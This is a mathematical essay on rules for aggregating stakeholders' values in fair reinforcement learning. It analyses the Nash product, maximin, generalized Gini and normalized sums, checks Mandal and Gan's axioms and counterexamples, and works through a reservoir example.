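A rule may violate the combined axiom only because it is sensitive to the stakeholders' units. A proof of the violation therefore doesn't show that the rule's ranking of two policies depends on a third, or that the rule favours particular policies.

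### A proof in logarithms

The uniqueness proof is short if all values are positive. By anonymity, (3, 1) and (1, 3) tie. Multiplying the first stakeholder's values by 3 turns these vectors into (9, 1) and (3, 3), which must also tie by rescaling invariance.

The same steps show that we can always multiply one stakeholder's value by some $k$ and divide another's by $k$ without affecting how good the vector is. By anonymity, $(k, 1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ ties with $(1, k, 1, \ldots, 1)$. If we multiply the first stakeholder's values by $v_1$, the second's by $v_2/k$ and every other stakeholder's by $v_i$, we find that

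$$\left(k v_1,\; v_2/k,\; v_3, \ldots, v_n\right) \sim \left(v_1, v_2, v_3, \ldots, v_n\right),$$

where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as". In logarithms, this step moves $\log k$ from one coordinate to another and leaves the sum $\log v_1 + \ldots + \log v_n$ unchanged. With at most $n-1$ such steps, we can make all the coordinates equal. For example, one step turns (8, 2, 4) into (4, 4, 4). Every vector therefore ties with the equal vector $(g, \ldots, g)$, where

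$$g = (v_1 \times \ldots \times v_n)^{1/n}.$$

Two vectors with the same sum of logarithms have the same $g$, so they tie. If the sums differ, the equal vector with the larger $g$ ranks higher by Pareto, and by transitivity the original vectors rank the same way. The rule therefore ranks vectors by the product of their components. Policy A is already (4, 4), B ties with about (4.24, 4.24) and C ties with about (4.58, 4.58), so by Pareto C ranks first, then B, then A.

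This is the characterization of the sum from the previous section, applied to logarithms. Multiplying a stakeholder's values by a constant adds a constant to their logarithms, so rescaling invariance becomes invariance under a separate shift for each stakeholder.

The proof doesn't use continuity, and weak Pareto is enough. Mandal and Gan take a longer route, which they adapt from Nakamura and Kaneko. For any vector $x$, they choose two equal vectors, one larger than $x$ in every coordinate and one smaller. Continuity provides a blend of the two that is exactly as good as $x$, and they call the common coordinate of this blend $F(x)$. They show that $F$ ranks vectors as the rule does and that rescaling leaves this ranking unchanged. A lemma that they attribute to Osborne then implies that $F$ is an increasing function of

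$$x_1^{c_1} \times \ldots \times x_n^{c_n}$$

for some non-negative constants. Finally, anonymity makes the constants equal.

Their construction uses four actions, two for the equal vectors and two for the vectors being compared. The proof in logarithms needs only three, because the argument for transitivity requires that any three vectors can occur in one profile. Kaneko (1984), in *Reformulation of the Nash social welfare function for a continuum of individuals*, also shows that continuity is unnecessary when the population is modeled as a continuum.

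The key step also shows that anyone who accepts these axioms must believe that doubling one stakeholder's value exactly makes up for halving another's, however much each of them has. For example, a change from (1, 100) to (2, 50) is neither better nor worse, although one stakeholder gains 1 and the other loses 50. The product therefore favours those with low values, even though it never compares the two values directly.

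### How little the best policy can leave someone

Mandal and Gan also prove that the policy that maximizes the product gives each of the $n$ stakeholders at least $1/n$ of what they would get under the policy that maximizes the minimum, as long as this minimum is above zero.

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy according to the product, and suppose we replace it with another policy π in a small fraction of episodes. The sum of the logarithms then changes at a rate proportional to

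$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{V^{\pi}(r_i)}{V^{\pi^*}(r_i)} - 1\right).$$

This can't be positive, or $\pi^*$ would not be the best policy. The $n$ ratios therefore add up to at most $n$, and since none is negative, none can exceed $n$.

Because π can be any policy, the inequality goes beyond the stated theorem and shows that each stakeholder gets at least $1/n$ of what they would get under their favourite policy. If the water authority can choose among the reservoir policies at random, the product is largest when it chooses B with probability 0.45 and C otherwise. The expected values are then (5.7, 4.75). The farmers get more than half of the 9 they would get under B, and the residents get more than half of the 7 they would get under C.

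### When a value is zero

Mandal and Gan allow rewards of zero, so a policy can have a value of zero for some stakeholder. Applying the combined axiom then requires dividing by zero. They state that the product satisfies Pareto "immediately" because it increases with each value, but it does not increase when another value is zero. For example, (0, 1) and (0, 2) both have a product of zero.

No other rule avoids the problem if rescaling invariance also applies to vectors with zeros. By anonymity, (0, 1) ties with (1, 0). Doubling the second stakeholder's values turns (0, 1) into (0, 2) and leaves (1, 0) unchanged, so (0, 2) also ties with (1, 0). By transitivity, (0, 1) ties with (0, 2), which violates strong Pareto.

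If we instead read the combined axiom as imposing nothing when a ratio is undefined, Mandal and Gan's continuity axiom causes a contradiction. For any positive $a$, the rule must rank $(a, 1)$ above $(a/4, 3)$, because its product is larger. By Pareto, $(a/4, 3)$ ranks above $(0, 2)$, so $(a, 1)$ does too. Since $(0, 2)$ ranks between $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, continuity requires some blend of those two to be exactly as good as $(0, 2)$. But every such blend has the form $(a, 1)$, which ranks above $(0, 2)$ if $a$ is positive and below it if $a$ is zero. The four axioms are therefore inconsistent whenever these values can occur, and the uniqueness theorem should be restricted to positive values. Weymark and Tsui reach the same conclusion for continuous orderings of vectors in general.

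Zeros can also make the product useless. Suppose a third group lives upstream and gets nothing under any of the three reservoir policies. Every policy then scores 0, so the product can't distinguish between them, even though the choice still matters to the farmers and residents. If policies can be chosen at random, this happens only when some stakeholder gets zero under every policy, because otherwise a random choice among the policies can give everyone a positive expected value.

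The authority could leave the upstream group out of the calculation without harming the group, since no policy helps it. But if one policy gave the group a value of 0.001 and all the others gave it 0, the product would rank that policy first, as long as the farmers and residents also got some positive value from it, however small. The result can therefore depend on whether a tiny value counts as zero.

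### One profile and many

The function $\phi$ in Mandal and Gan's theorem is the same for all reward functions, but the axioms don't guarantee this. Pareto, continuity and the combined axiom only concern how policies rank under a given profile of reward functions. Anonymity requires equal scores in different profiles only when the stakeholders have exchanged reward functions. For example, a measure that equals the product of a policy's values if at least one reward is exactly 1, and twice that product otherwise, satisfies all four axioms on positive values. It gives a policy with values (4, 4) a score of 16 in some profiles and 32 in others, so no single $\phi$ works for all profiles.

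The ranking within each profile is still that of the product, which is all a welfare rule has to provide. The difference matters if someone uses the scores for another purpose. For example, an authority that is unsure about the residents' reward function might average a policy's scores over several possible functions. The axioms don't justify any particular way of averaging them, because they allow $\phi$ to differ between profiles.

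Another complication is that mixing ties the policies' values together, so not every profile can occur and the welfarism theorem does not apply directly. Mandal and Gan avoid this by using policies that always take the same action. If action $a$ gives stakeholder $i$ a reward of $x_i$ in every state, always taking $a$ gives that stakeholder a value of $H x_i$ over $H$ steps, whatever the transition probabilities. The value vectors of these policies can be chosen independently of each other, and the combined axiom extends the resulting ordering to all other policies.

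This works only because the rule must handle many reward functions. Suppose the authority considers only the present ones, and only B, C and random choices between them. All the value vectors then lie on the line

$$5v_1 + 6v_2 = 57.$$

If two pairs of vectors on this line had the same ratios, we could turn one pair into the other by rescaling the coordinates. Since two points determine a line, the rescaling would have to map the line onto itself, and only multiplying both coordinates by 1 does that. So no two different pairs have the same ratios, and the combined axiom allows any ranking of these policies, including those of maximin and the sum. Someone who agrees with Little and Samuelson that only people's actual preferences matter can therefore accept the axiom in this case without accepting the product.

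### Where to put the zero

The Nash product does not depend on the stakeholders' units, but it does depend on their zeros. Adding 10 to all the farmers' values changes the three vectors to (14, 4), (19, 2) and (13, 7), and the ranking from C, B, A to C, A, B. We can also describe this as lowering the farmers' zero by 10. Other choices of zero have larger effects:

| Farmers' zero | Residents' zero | A | B | C | Ranking |
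|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 18 | 21 | C, B, A |
| −10 | 0 | 56 | 38 | 91 | C, A, B |
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 14 | B, C, A |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 2.75 | A, B, C |
| −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,008,016 | 1,011,018 | 1,010,021 | B, C, A |

Under the Nash product, the choice of zeros can make any of the three policies win, just as the choice of the residents' unit can under maximin. If a zero is too high, some values become negative and the product is no longer usable. For example, it would score (−2, −3) at 6 and (1, 1) at 1, although the first vector is worse for both stakeholders.

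In the last row of the table, the zero is far below every policy, and the product ranks the policies in the same order as the sum. When all values are near 1,000, gaining 5 and losing 5 change a value by almost the same proportion, so the product no longer gives noticeable priority to whoever is worse off.

In reinforcement learning, it is easy to move the zero by accident. With a single reward function and a fixed number of steps, adding a constant to every reward raises the value of every policy equally and doesn't change which is best, so an engineer has no reason to worry about it. But adding 1 to each farmer's reward at every step of a ten-step process adds 10 to all their values, which is enough to reverse the Nash product's ranking of A and B.

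Nakamura and Kaneko's origin gives the zero a definite meaning. If the origin becomes worse for the farmers relative to the three policies, their attitude to gambles changes, and the ranking responds to a real change in preferences. In Nash's theory of bargaining, the zero is instead the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Kaneko (1980), in *An extension of the Nash bargaining problem and the Nash social welfare*, extends Nash's solution to sets of outcomes that need not be convex and shows that the extended theory is formally equivalent to the Nash social welfare function. The two theories can still recommend very different outcomes, because a failure to agree is usually far from the worst that could happen.

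An example from Guillermo Owen's textbook *Game Theory* (1968) illustrates this. A rich man and a poor man will receive $100 if they agree on how to divide it. The poor man has savings of $100 and a logarithmic utility of wealth, while the rich man's utility is proportional to the amount he receives. If failure to agree counts as zero, the product is largest when the rich man gets about $54 and the poor man about $46. The poor man gets less because each extra dollar matters less to him as his share grows, whereas the rich man's utility rises steadily. This may be a good prediction of how they would bargain, but it is hard to defend as fair.

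Failure to agree can't be the origin in Nakamura and Kaneko's sense, because both men would still have savings they could lose, so it isn't among the worst states for either. Suppose instead that each has only $10 at the origin, that the rich man has $10,000 now, and that both have logarithmic utility. The rich man's utility is almost linear in money over a range of $100, so Owen's assumption still holds approximately. The product of their gains over the origin is then largest when the poor man gets the whole $100. Measuring gains from this lower origin includes what the rich man already has, which the bargaining solution leaves out.

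This answers Owen's example, but it doesn't determine how bad the origin should be. If the origin is a catastrophe so bad that all the available policies are nearly equally good by comparison, the product behaves like a sum in which each stakeholder's values are divided by their distance from the origin. The residents' gains then count for less if the residents dread the catastrophe more than the farmers do, but this difference in dread seems to have little to do with how the authority should run a reservoir.

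Mandal and Gan's zero is a total reward of zero. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can do worse, but every policy may do better. This zero is the worst state in Nakamura and Kaneko's sense only if the reward designer has given 0 that meaning for every stakeholder. The guarantee of $1/n$ depends on the same choice, because moving the zero changes what counts as $1/n$ of a stakeholder's best value.

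### Unequal exponents

Without anonymity, the other axioms allow any weighted product with positive exponents, as in Weymark and Tsui's theorem for positive vectors. Each of these rules satisfies the combined axiom for the same reason the Nash product does.

This matters most when the coordinates are objectives, for which anonymity is hard to defend. The exponents determine the exchange rate between objectives. If a vehicle buyer makes the exponent for safety twice that for speed, a 1% increase in safety offsets about a 2% reduction in speed.

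In the reservoir example, moving from equal exponents to 8 for the farmers and 7 for the residents is enough to change the winner from C to B. Policy A doesn't win with any exponents, because it beats B only if the farmers' share of the total exponent is below about 0.46 and beats C only if that share is above about 0.66.

Dropping anonymity also makes continuity necessary. Of the remaining axioms, only continuity excludes a rule that ranks policies by the farmers' values and uses the residents' values only to break ties. That rule satisfies strong Pareto and the combined axiom, but it isn't a weighted product, since no gain to the residents can make up for even the smallest loss to the farmers.

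Someone who drops anonymity must therefore choose the exponents, much as they would have to choose the weights in a weighted sum. Unlike those weights, the exponents do not need adjusting whenever a stakeholder's unit changes.

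## Why maximin and generalized Gini fail the combined axiom

Maximin and generalized Gini violate the combined axiom only because they depend on the stakeholders' units. Mandal and Gan prove the violations with small numerical examples. The examples work for maximin and for every generalized Gini rule with two stakeholders except one, for which the February 2023 version of their paper contains an arithmetic error. The error is easy to fix, and the conclusion is correct for all weights.

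### The maximin counterexample

The decision process has one state, two actions (a and b) and two stakeholders. In the first profile, the first stakeholder gets a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b, and the second gets 1/4 for a and 3/4 for b. The second profile multiplies the second stakeholder's rewards by four, to 1 for a and 3 for b, and leaves the first stakeholder's unchanged.

Policy $\pi_1$ takes each action half the time. Policy $\pi_2$ takes a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4, so in the first profile it gives the second stakeholder an average reward per step of

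$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{3}{8}.$$

The other averages follow in the same way:

| | Vector of $\pi_1$ | Vector of $\pi_2$ | Ratios | Maximin prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | (1/2, 1/2) | (3/4, 3/8) | 2/3 and 4/3 | $\pi_1$, by 1/2 to 3/8 |
| Second profile | (1/2, 2) | (3/4, 3/2) | 2/3 and 4/3 | $\pi_2$, by 3/4 to 1/2 |

Over $H$ steps, every value is $H$ times as large, which changes neither the ratios nor the rankings. Since the ratios are the same in both profiles, the combined axiom requires the same ranking, but maximin reverses it. In the first profile, the second stakeholder is the worse off of the two under $\pi_2$. In the second profile, the first stakeholder is the worse off under both policies but does better under $\pi_2$, so maximin ranks $\pi_2$ higher.

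The reward of 3 violates Mandal and Gan's assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Dividing every reward in the second profile by 3 fixes this. The vectors become (1/6, 2/3) and (1/4, 1/2), the ratios stay the same, and maximin still prefers $\pi_2$.

### The same vectors under generalized Gini

Let $w_1$ be the weight on the worse-off stakeholder and $w_2 = 1 - w_1$ the weight on the better-off one. The two policies then have these scores:

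| | Score of $\pi_1$ | Score of $\pi_2$ | $\pi_1$ wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | $\frac{1}{2}$ | $\frac{3}{8} + \frac{3}{8}w_2$ | $w_2 < 1/3$ |
| Second profile | $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3}{2}w_2$ | $\frac{3}{4} + \frac{3}{4}w_2$ | $w_2 > 1/3$ |

The winner changes from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ if $w_2$ is below 1/3, as it does under maximin, and from $\pi_2$ to $\pi_1$ if $w_2$ is above 1/3. The second case includes equal weights, so the sum violates the axiom too. Its totals are 1 for $\pi_1$ and 9/8 for $\pi_2$ in the first profile, and 5/2 and 9/4 in the second.

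When $w_2$ is exactly 1/3, the policies tie in both profiles, and the example proves nothing. Mandal and Gan therefore use different rewards for this case. The second stakeholder now gets 1/2 for a and 2/3 for b in the first profile, and twice as much in the second. They state that $\pi_1$ wins in the first profile and loses in the second, but $\pi_2$ wins in both:

| | Vector of $\pi_1$ | Vector of $\pi_2$ | Score of $\pi_1$ | Score of $\pi_2$ |
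|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | (1/2, 7/12) | (3/4, 13/24) | 19/36 | 22/36 |
| Second profile | (1/2, 7/6) | (3/4, 13/12) | 26/36 | 31/36 |

The method is sound, but with these vectors the ranking reverses only if we multiply the second stakeholder's values by more than 12, so doubling the rewards is not enough.

A different pair of vectors gives a simpler example. Suppose that action a gives the stakeholders (0.1, 0.1) and action b gives them (0.2, 0.06), and compare always taking a with always taking b. Then multiply the second stakeholder's rewards by ten, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1. With weights 2/3 and 1/3, the scores are:

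| | Always a | Always b | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.06) | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| Second profile | (0.1, 1) | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.400 | 0.333 |

The winner changes from b to a, as required.

The violation also follows from the uniqueness theorem, whose proof in logarithms uses only anonymity, weak Pareto and the combined axiom. Every generalized Gini rule satisfies the first two but ranks some vectors differently from the Nash product, so it must violate the combined axiom.

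### Why changing the weights does not help

As in the examples, whenever two stakeholders disagree about two policies with positive values, some change of scale reverses the ranking. This holds for any weights.

Let the first stakeholder prefer y and the second prefer x, so that $x_1 < y_1$ and $x_2 > y_2$, and multiply the second stakeholder's values by $k$. If $k$ is large enough, the first stakeholder is worse off under both policies, and the score of x minus the score of y is

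$$w_2\,k\,(x_2 - y_2) - w_1\,(y_1 - x_1).$$

If $k$ is small enough, the second stakeholder is worse off under both, the weights change places, and the difference is

$$w_1\,k\,(x_2 - y_2) - w_2\,(y_1 - x_1).$$

If $w_2$ is positive, the first expression becomes positive once $k$ is large enough, so x wins, and the second becomes negative once $k$ is close enough to zero, so y wins. At both extremes, the stakeholder with the larger numbers decides the outcome, because a difference of thousands for one stakeholder outweighs a difference of a few units for the other, even after weighting.

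Under maximin, $w_2$ is zero, so the first expression is always negative and the second always positive. This means y wins when $k$ is large and x wins when it is small. In both cases, the stakeholder with the smaller numbers decides the outcome. Someone who wants to favour the residents would therefore choose a unit that makes the residents' values large under generalized Gini and small under maximin.

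Between these extremes, a generalized Gini rule can change its ranking more than once. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Mandal and Gan's original vectors (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 3/8) give the following results:

| Factor for the second stakeholder's values | Winner |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | $\pi_2$ |
| Between 0.5 and 1.25 | $\pi_1$ |
| Between 1.25 and 8 | $\pi_2$ |
| Above 8 | $\pi_1$ |

Policy $\pi_1$ wins when the factor is near 1 because it then gives both stakeholders almost the same value, and the rule favours equal values. From 1.25 to 8, the first stakeholder is usually the worse off, which favours $\pi_2$. Above 8, the second stakeholder's values are so large that they determine the result even with a weight of 0.2, and $\pi_1$ wins again. Mandal and Gan's two profiles correspond to factors of 1 and 4. Comparing factors of 1 and 10 would have shown no reversal for these weights, so a single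 test with one rescaling cannot show that a rule is insensitive to units.

### More than two stakeholders

Mandal and Gan remark that duplicating the reward functions extends their examples to more stakeholders. This works for maximin because copies of a value do not affect the minimum. It can fail for generalized Gini because the copies take up positions in the sorted list, which changes how much weight each side gets.

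With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, adding a copy of either stakeholder to the original example does not make the ranking reverse between the two profiles. If we copy the second stakeholder, $\pi_1$ wins in both, by 0.50 to 0.41 and then by 1.10 to 1.05. If we copy the first, $\pi_2$ wins in both, by 0.53 to 0.50 and then by 0.83 to 0.65.

A more reliable method is to add stakeholders who always get a reward of 1. Since all rewards are between 0 and 1, nobody is better off than these stakeholders, so we can place them last in the sorted list. They add the same amount to both policies' scores, and the first two weights apply to the original two stakeholders. With the same three weights, the vectors (0.1, 0.1, 1) and (0.2, 0.06, 1) score 0.190 and 0.196. Multiplying the second stakeholder's values by ten changes the scores to 0.46 and 0.40, which reverses the ranking.

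The same method works for any number of stakeholders. If the first weight is exactly twice the second, as it is here, we need the vectors from the corrected example. For all other weights, Mandal and Gan's original vectors are enough once we divide the second profile by 3.

### Binary independence and strong neutrality still hold

Mandal and Gan conclude from their first example that maximin "does not satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives". Maximin does violate their combined axiom, but it satisfies the classical condition for utility vectors. In the example, the vector of $\pi_1$ changes from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/2, 2), and the vector of $\pi_2$ also changes, so neither binary independence nor strong neutrality applies. Maximin and generalized Gini each apply one fixed ordering of vectors to every profile, so neither rule can violate either condition.

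We can check this by adding a third action, c, with any rewards, to Mandal and Gan's decision process. Since $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ never take c, their value vectors stay the same, and so do their scores under maximin, generalized Gini and the sum.

The reversal is a mistake only if the factor of four represents a change of unit and not a real improvement for the second stakeholder. In some applications, all stakeholders share a unit. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) uses generalized Gini to control the traffic lights at a simulated eight-lane junction, and measures every lane's waiting time in simulator steps. If waiting times in one lane grow tenfold, drivers in that lane are worse off, and a fair controller should probably respond.

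### How other papers describe the difference

Mandal and Gan show in their appendix that maximin and generalized Gini both satisfy anonymity and continuity. Generalized Gini also satisfies strong Pareto if its weights are positive and strictly decreasing, in which case it violates only the combined axiom. The statement in their abstract that earlier objectives "fail to satisfy all four axioms" therefore shouldn't be read to mean that these two rules satisfy none of them.

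*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) lists scale invariance separately from independence. Williams trains language models using separate scores for principles such as factuality and toxicity, and compares seven ways of combining these scores. Citing Nakamura and Kaneko, Williams states that the Nash product is the only one with Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

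This list is more informative than a single combined axiom, but it doesn't show which property each of the other rules lacks. All seven calculate a result from the vector of scores alone, so they satisfy binary independence. The ordinary average has every property on the list except scale invariance. Maximin also lacks scale invariance, and it fails Pareto optimality if that means strong Pareto.

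Williams used GPT-4-Turbo to compare small language models trained with the different combinations, and found that the differences were indistinguishable from noise. These results give no additional reason to prefer the Nash product, so the case for it in this setting depends on whether the separate scores lack a common scale.

*Nash Welfare Guarantees for Fair and Efficient Coverage* (2022) describes the product more clearly, listing scale freeness, symmetry and the Pigou–Dalton principle as its properties. Generalized Gini with strictly decreasing weights also satisfies symmetry and the Pigou–Dalton principle, so of the three properties, only scale freeness separates the two rules.

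The papers that recommend generalized Gini don't contradict this. Weng and Siddique et al. both require efficiency, equal treatment and the Pigou–Dalton principle, none of which concerns stakeholders' units. Generalized Gini satisfies all three, and so does the Nash product when values are positive. Mandal and Gan's combined axiom excludes generalized Gini only because it adds rescaling invariance.

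### Maximin and strong Pareto

Maximin also violates strong Pareto, which most generalized Gini rules satisfy. Mandal and Gan again use one state and two actions. The first stakeholder gets a reward of 1 for either action, while the second gets 1 for a and 2 for b. Over $H$ steps, always taking a gives $(H, H)$ and always taking b gives $(H, 2H)$. The second policy dominates the first, but the minimum is $H$ for both, so maximin ranks them equally. Halving all the rewards brings them into the required range without changing the result.

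Maximin never ranks a dominated policy above the one that dominates it, and it satisfies weak Pareto because the minimum rises if everyone's value rises. But a program that stops at the first policy with the highest minimum may return the policy of always taking a, which gives the second stakeholder half of what they could have had without reducing anyone else's value.

This result also depends on units. If we halve only the second stakeholder's values, the vectors per step become (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), and maximin ranks b higher. The second stakeholder's gain affects the ranking only if that stakeholder is the worse-off one, and a change of unit can alter who is worse off.

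One remedy is to break ties in the minimum by the sum. The chosen policy then can't be dominated, because any policy that dominated it would have at least as high a minimum and a larger sum. Leximin also satisfies strong Pareto, and Weng describes it as an improvement on maximin. But leximin prefers a vector in which everyone has 1 to one in which a single person has 0 and everyone else has 100, which Weng considers debatable. Maximin with ties broken by the sum has the same preference, because the minimums, 1 and 0, are not tied.

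Both remedies sacrifice continuity, for the reason given earlier for leximin.

Siddique and colleagues mention another option, a "regularized" maximin that puts almost all the weight on the worst-off stakeholder and a small positive weight on each of the others. This is a generalized Gini rule, so it satisfies both strong Pareto and continuity. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, (4, 9) scores 4.05 and beats (4, 4), which scores 4. But the worst-off stakeholder no longer has absolute priority, since (3.9, 14) scores 4.001 and also beats (4, 4).

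Generalized Gini satisfies strong Pareto whenever all the weights are positive. Raising one stakeholder's value lowers none of the sorted coordinates and raises at least one, so the score rises. The weights are strictly decreasing in Mandal and Gan's proof, but they don't have to be.

The problem returns when some weights are zero. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, allow zero weights in a study of recommender systems, and state that positive weights guarantee that the best policies are Pareto-optimal. One of their rules divides the weight between the total for the least satisfied fraction of users and the total for all users. If all the weight goes to the first total and the fraction is 20%, the rule ignores any gain to the eight most satisfied of ten users.

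### Which rules satisfy which conditions

Siddique and colleagues provide a formula that helps to show why generalized Gini is continuous. A generalized Gini score is the smallest weighted sum that we can get by assigning the weights to the stakeholders in any order. For two stakeholders, this is

$$\min\left(w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2,\; w_2 v_1 + w_1 v_2\right).$$

The formula works because the sum is smallest when the largest weight goes to the smallest value. If we gradually blend one policy into another, as Mandal and Gan's continuity axiom requires, each weighted sum changes linearly. The smallest sum then changes without jumps, so for every score between those of the two policies, some blend achieves it. Maximin is the case in which $w_1$ is 1, so the same argument applies.

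The following table assumes that all values are positive and that there are at least two stakeholders. The power means have a finite, nonzero $p \le 1$.

| Rule | Binary independence | Strong neutrality | Combined axiom | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
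| Generalized Gini, all weights positive | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized Gini, some weights zero | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power means | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted product, unequal positive exponents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| One stakeholder's values decide | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

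## Rules for values without a common scale

The Nash product does not need a common scale, but it needs a meaningful zero for each stakeholder. Reward functions learned separately may have neither. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that a person's behaviour can't reveal the scale or zero of their reward function, because changing either leaves their best policy the same.

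Learning from comparisons has a similar problem. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is common in training on human feedback, the difference between two options' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person picks one over the other. If one person picks the same option 95% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time, their reward differences are about 2.9 and 1.0. The first person may care more about the choice, or may just answer more consistently.

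Sen's theorem shows that a rule unaffected by separate changes to each stakeholder's scale and zero point can satisfy binary independence and weak Pareto only by following a dictator. An authority that wants to treat stakeholders equally without comparing their units must therefore give up binary independence or a transitive ranking.

### Rescaling values to run from 0 to 1

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, rescale each stakeholder's values so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then add them. If $m_i$ and $M_i$ are stakeholder $i$'s lowest and highest values, a policy with the vector $v$ scores

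$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v_i - m_i}{M_i - m_i}.$$

A stakeholder who is indifferent among all the policies adds 0 to every score. Changing a stakeholder's unit or zero point has no effect, because the change cancels in the fraction.

This rule is easy to apply to a decision process. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds $M_i$ by maximizing stakeholder $i$'s reward and $m_i$ by maximizing its negative. Dividing each reward function by $M_i - m_i$ and adding the results gives a single reward function to maximize. With $n$ stakeholders, this requires solving $2n + 1$ ordinary learning problems, however many policies there are.

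Among the three reservoir policies, A = (4, 4) scores 0.57, while B = (9, 2) and C = (3, 7) score 1.00 each. Now suppose there is a fourth policy, D:

| Fourth policy | Farmers' range | Residents' range | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = (5, 5) | 3 to 9 | 2 to 7 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| D = (20, 1) | 3 to 20 | 1 to 7 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The values of A and B are the same in both rows, but their ranking reverses, which violates binary independence. The farmers get 5 more from B than from A, and the residents get 2 less, so B wins only if the farmers' range is less than 2.5 times the residents'. The farmers' range is 1.2 times the residents' in the first row and 2.8 times in the second.

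Dhillon and Mertens accept such reversals. Their axioms weaken Arrow's, mainly by letting social preferences depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another. They still require the ranking to ignore redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the others is exactly as good for everyone. For example, (5, 5) is redundant because choosing A, B and C with probabilities 2/13, 4/13 and 7/13 gives the same expected values. The option (20, 1) is not, because no lottery over A, B and C gives those expected values.

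Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use a broader category. They call an option comparable if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the others, where the lottery can differ from person to person. The vector (8, 6) is comparable to A, B and C because 8 lies in the farmers' range and 6 in the residents', although no single lottery gives both values. They prove that, with at least $2n + 4$ possible options, the normalized sum is the only rule that ignores comparable options and satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms for society's preferences.

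The proof builds on John Harsanyi's 1955 result that if society's preferences satisfy these axioms and Pareto indifference, they must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. To find the weights for two stakeholders, we normalize their utilities and add two options with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both are comparable to the existing options, so adding them doesn't change how the existing options are ranked. Exchanging the stakeholders turns one vector into the other, so by anonymity and weak neutrality the two options must tie, which means the weights are equal.

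### Which policies to normalize over

Peitler and Schlag distinguish two versions of the rule. One normalizes over the options currently available, so it ignores preferences about anything else, but its ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available. The other normalizes over every option that could ever be available. Its ranking doesn't depend on which options are currently available, but it depends on preferences about options nobody can currently choose.

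If only two policies are available, normalizing over them amounts to a majority vote, because every stakeholder with a preference gives 1 to one policy and 0 to the other. An authority that considers one proposal at a time could therefore end up in a Condorcet cycle. For public policy, Peitler and Schlag recommend normalizing over all possible options, partly because this keeps successive decisions consistent. For bargaining, they prefer to normalize over the agreements that nobody would reject.

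In Peitler and Schlag's public policy example, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35. If the government banned different prices, everyone would pay $30. Consumer surplus, the amount by which a purchase is worth more to buyers than its price, would fall from $10,000 to $2,500 for students and rise from $61,250 to $80,000 for adults. The total would rise, which favours the ban. Peitler and Schlag instead divide each group's surplus by what it would be if the good were sold at cost. The students' share then falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and the adults' rises from 0.25 to 0.33, so with equal numbers of students and adults, the ban makes things worse by this measure. If we normalized over only these two pricing schemes, the schemes would tie.

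A fixed reference set solves the problem of a changing list, but it doesn't restore binary independence, which compares different profiles over the same policies. Suppose D is always in the reference set. If the water authority revises its estimate of D's values from (5, 5) to (20, 1), the ranking of A and B still reverses.

The set of all possible policies also includes absurd ones. Suppose the authority could deliberately flood the shore, with values of (3, −13). Including this policy widens the residents' range from 5 to 20, and B now beats C by 1.75 to 1.00, although they tied before. The worse the flood would be for the residents, the less their other losses count, even though nobody would choose to flood the shore. The choice of origin for the Nash product had a similar problem.

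*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow recognized this sensitivity to dominated options in 1951, and it normalizes over only the undominated options. This excludes the deliberate flood, which A dominates, but not (20, 1), which is better for the farmers than any other policy, so the ranking of A and B can still reverse.

### Equal variance

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) argues that giving each person's utilities the same variance is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. This means dividing each stakeholder's values by their standard deviation.

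To see the appeal of dividing values by their standard deviation, suppose there are ten policies. One stakeholder values one policy at 1 and the rest at 0, while another values five at 1 and five at 0. Both stakeholders' values already range from 0 to 1, but the first has a preference in only 9 of the 45 pairs of policies and the second in 25. The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, so dividing by them gives each of the first stakeholder's preferences more weight than each of the second's. The squared differences between policies then sum to 100 over all pairs for both stakeholders.

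The forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* also considers the gap between a person's best and average utility. Both alternatives violate binary independence in the reservoir example. As before, B beats A if the number we divide the farmers' values by is less than 2.5 times the number for the residents:

| Divide each stakeholder's values by | Farmers' divisor relative to residents', D = (5, 5) | The same, D = (20, 1) |
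|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.20 | 2.83 |
| Standard deviation | 1.26 | 2.94 |
| Gap between best and average | 1.50 | 3.14 |

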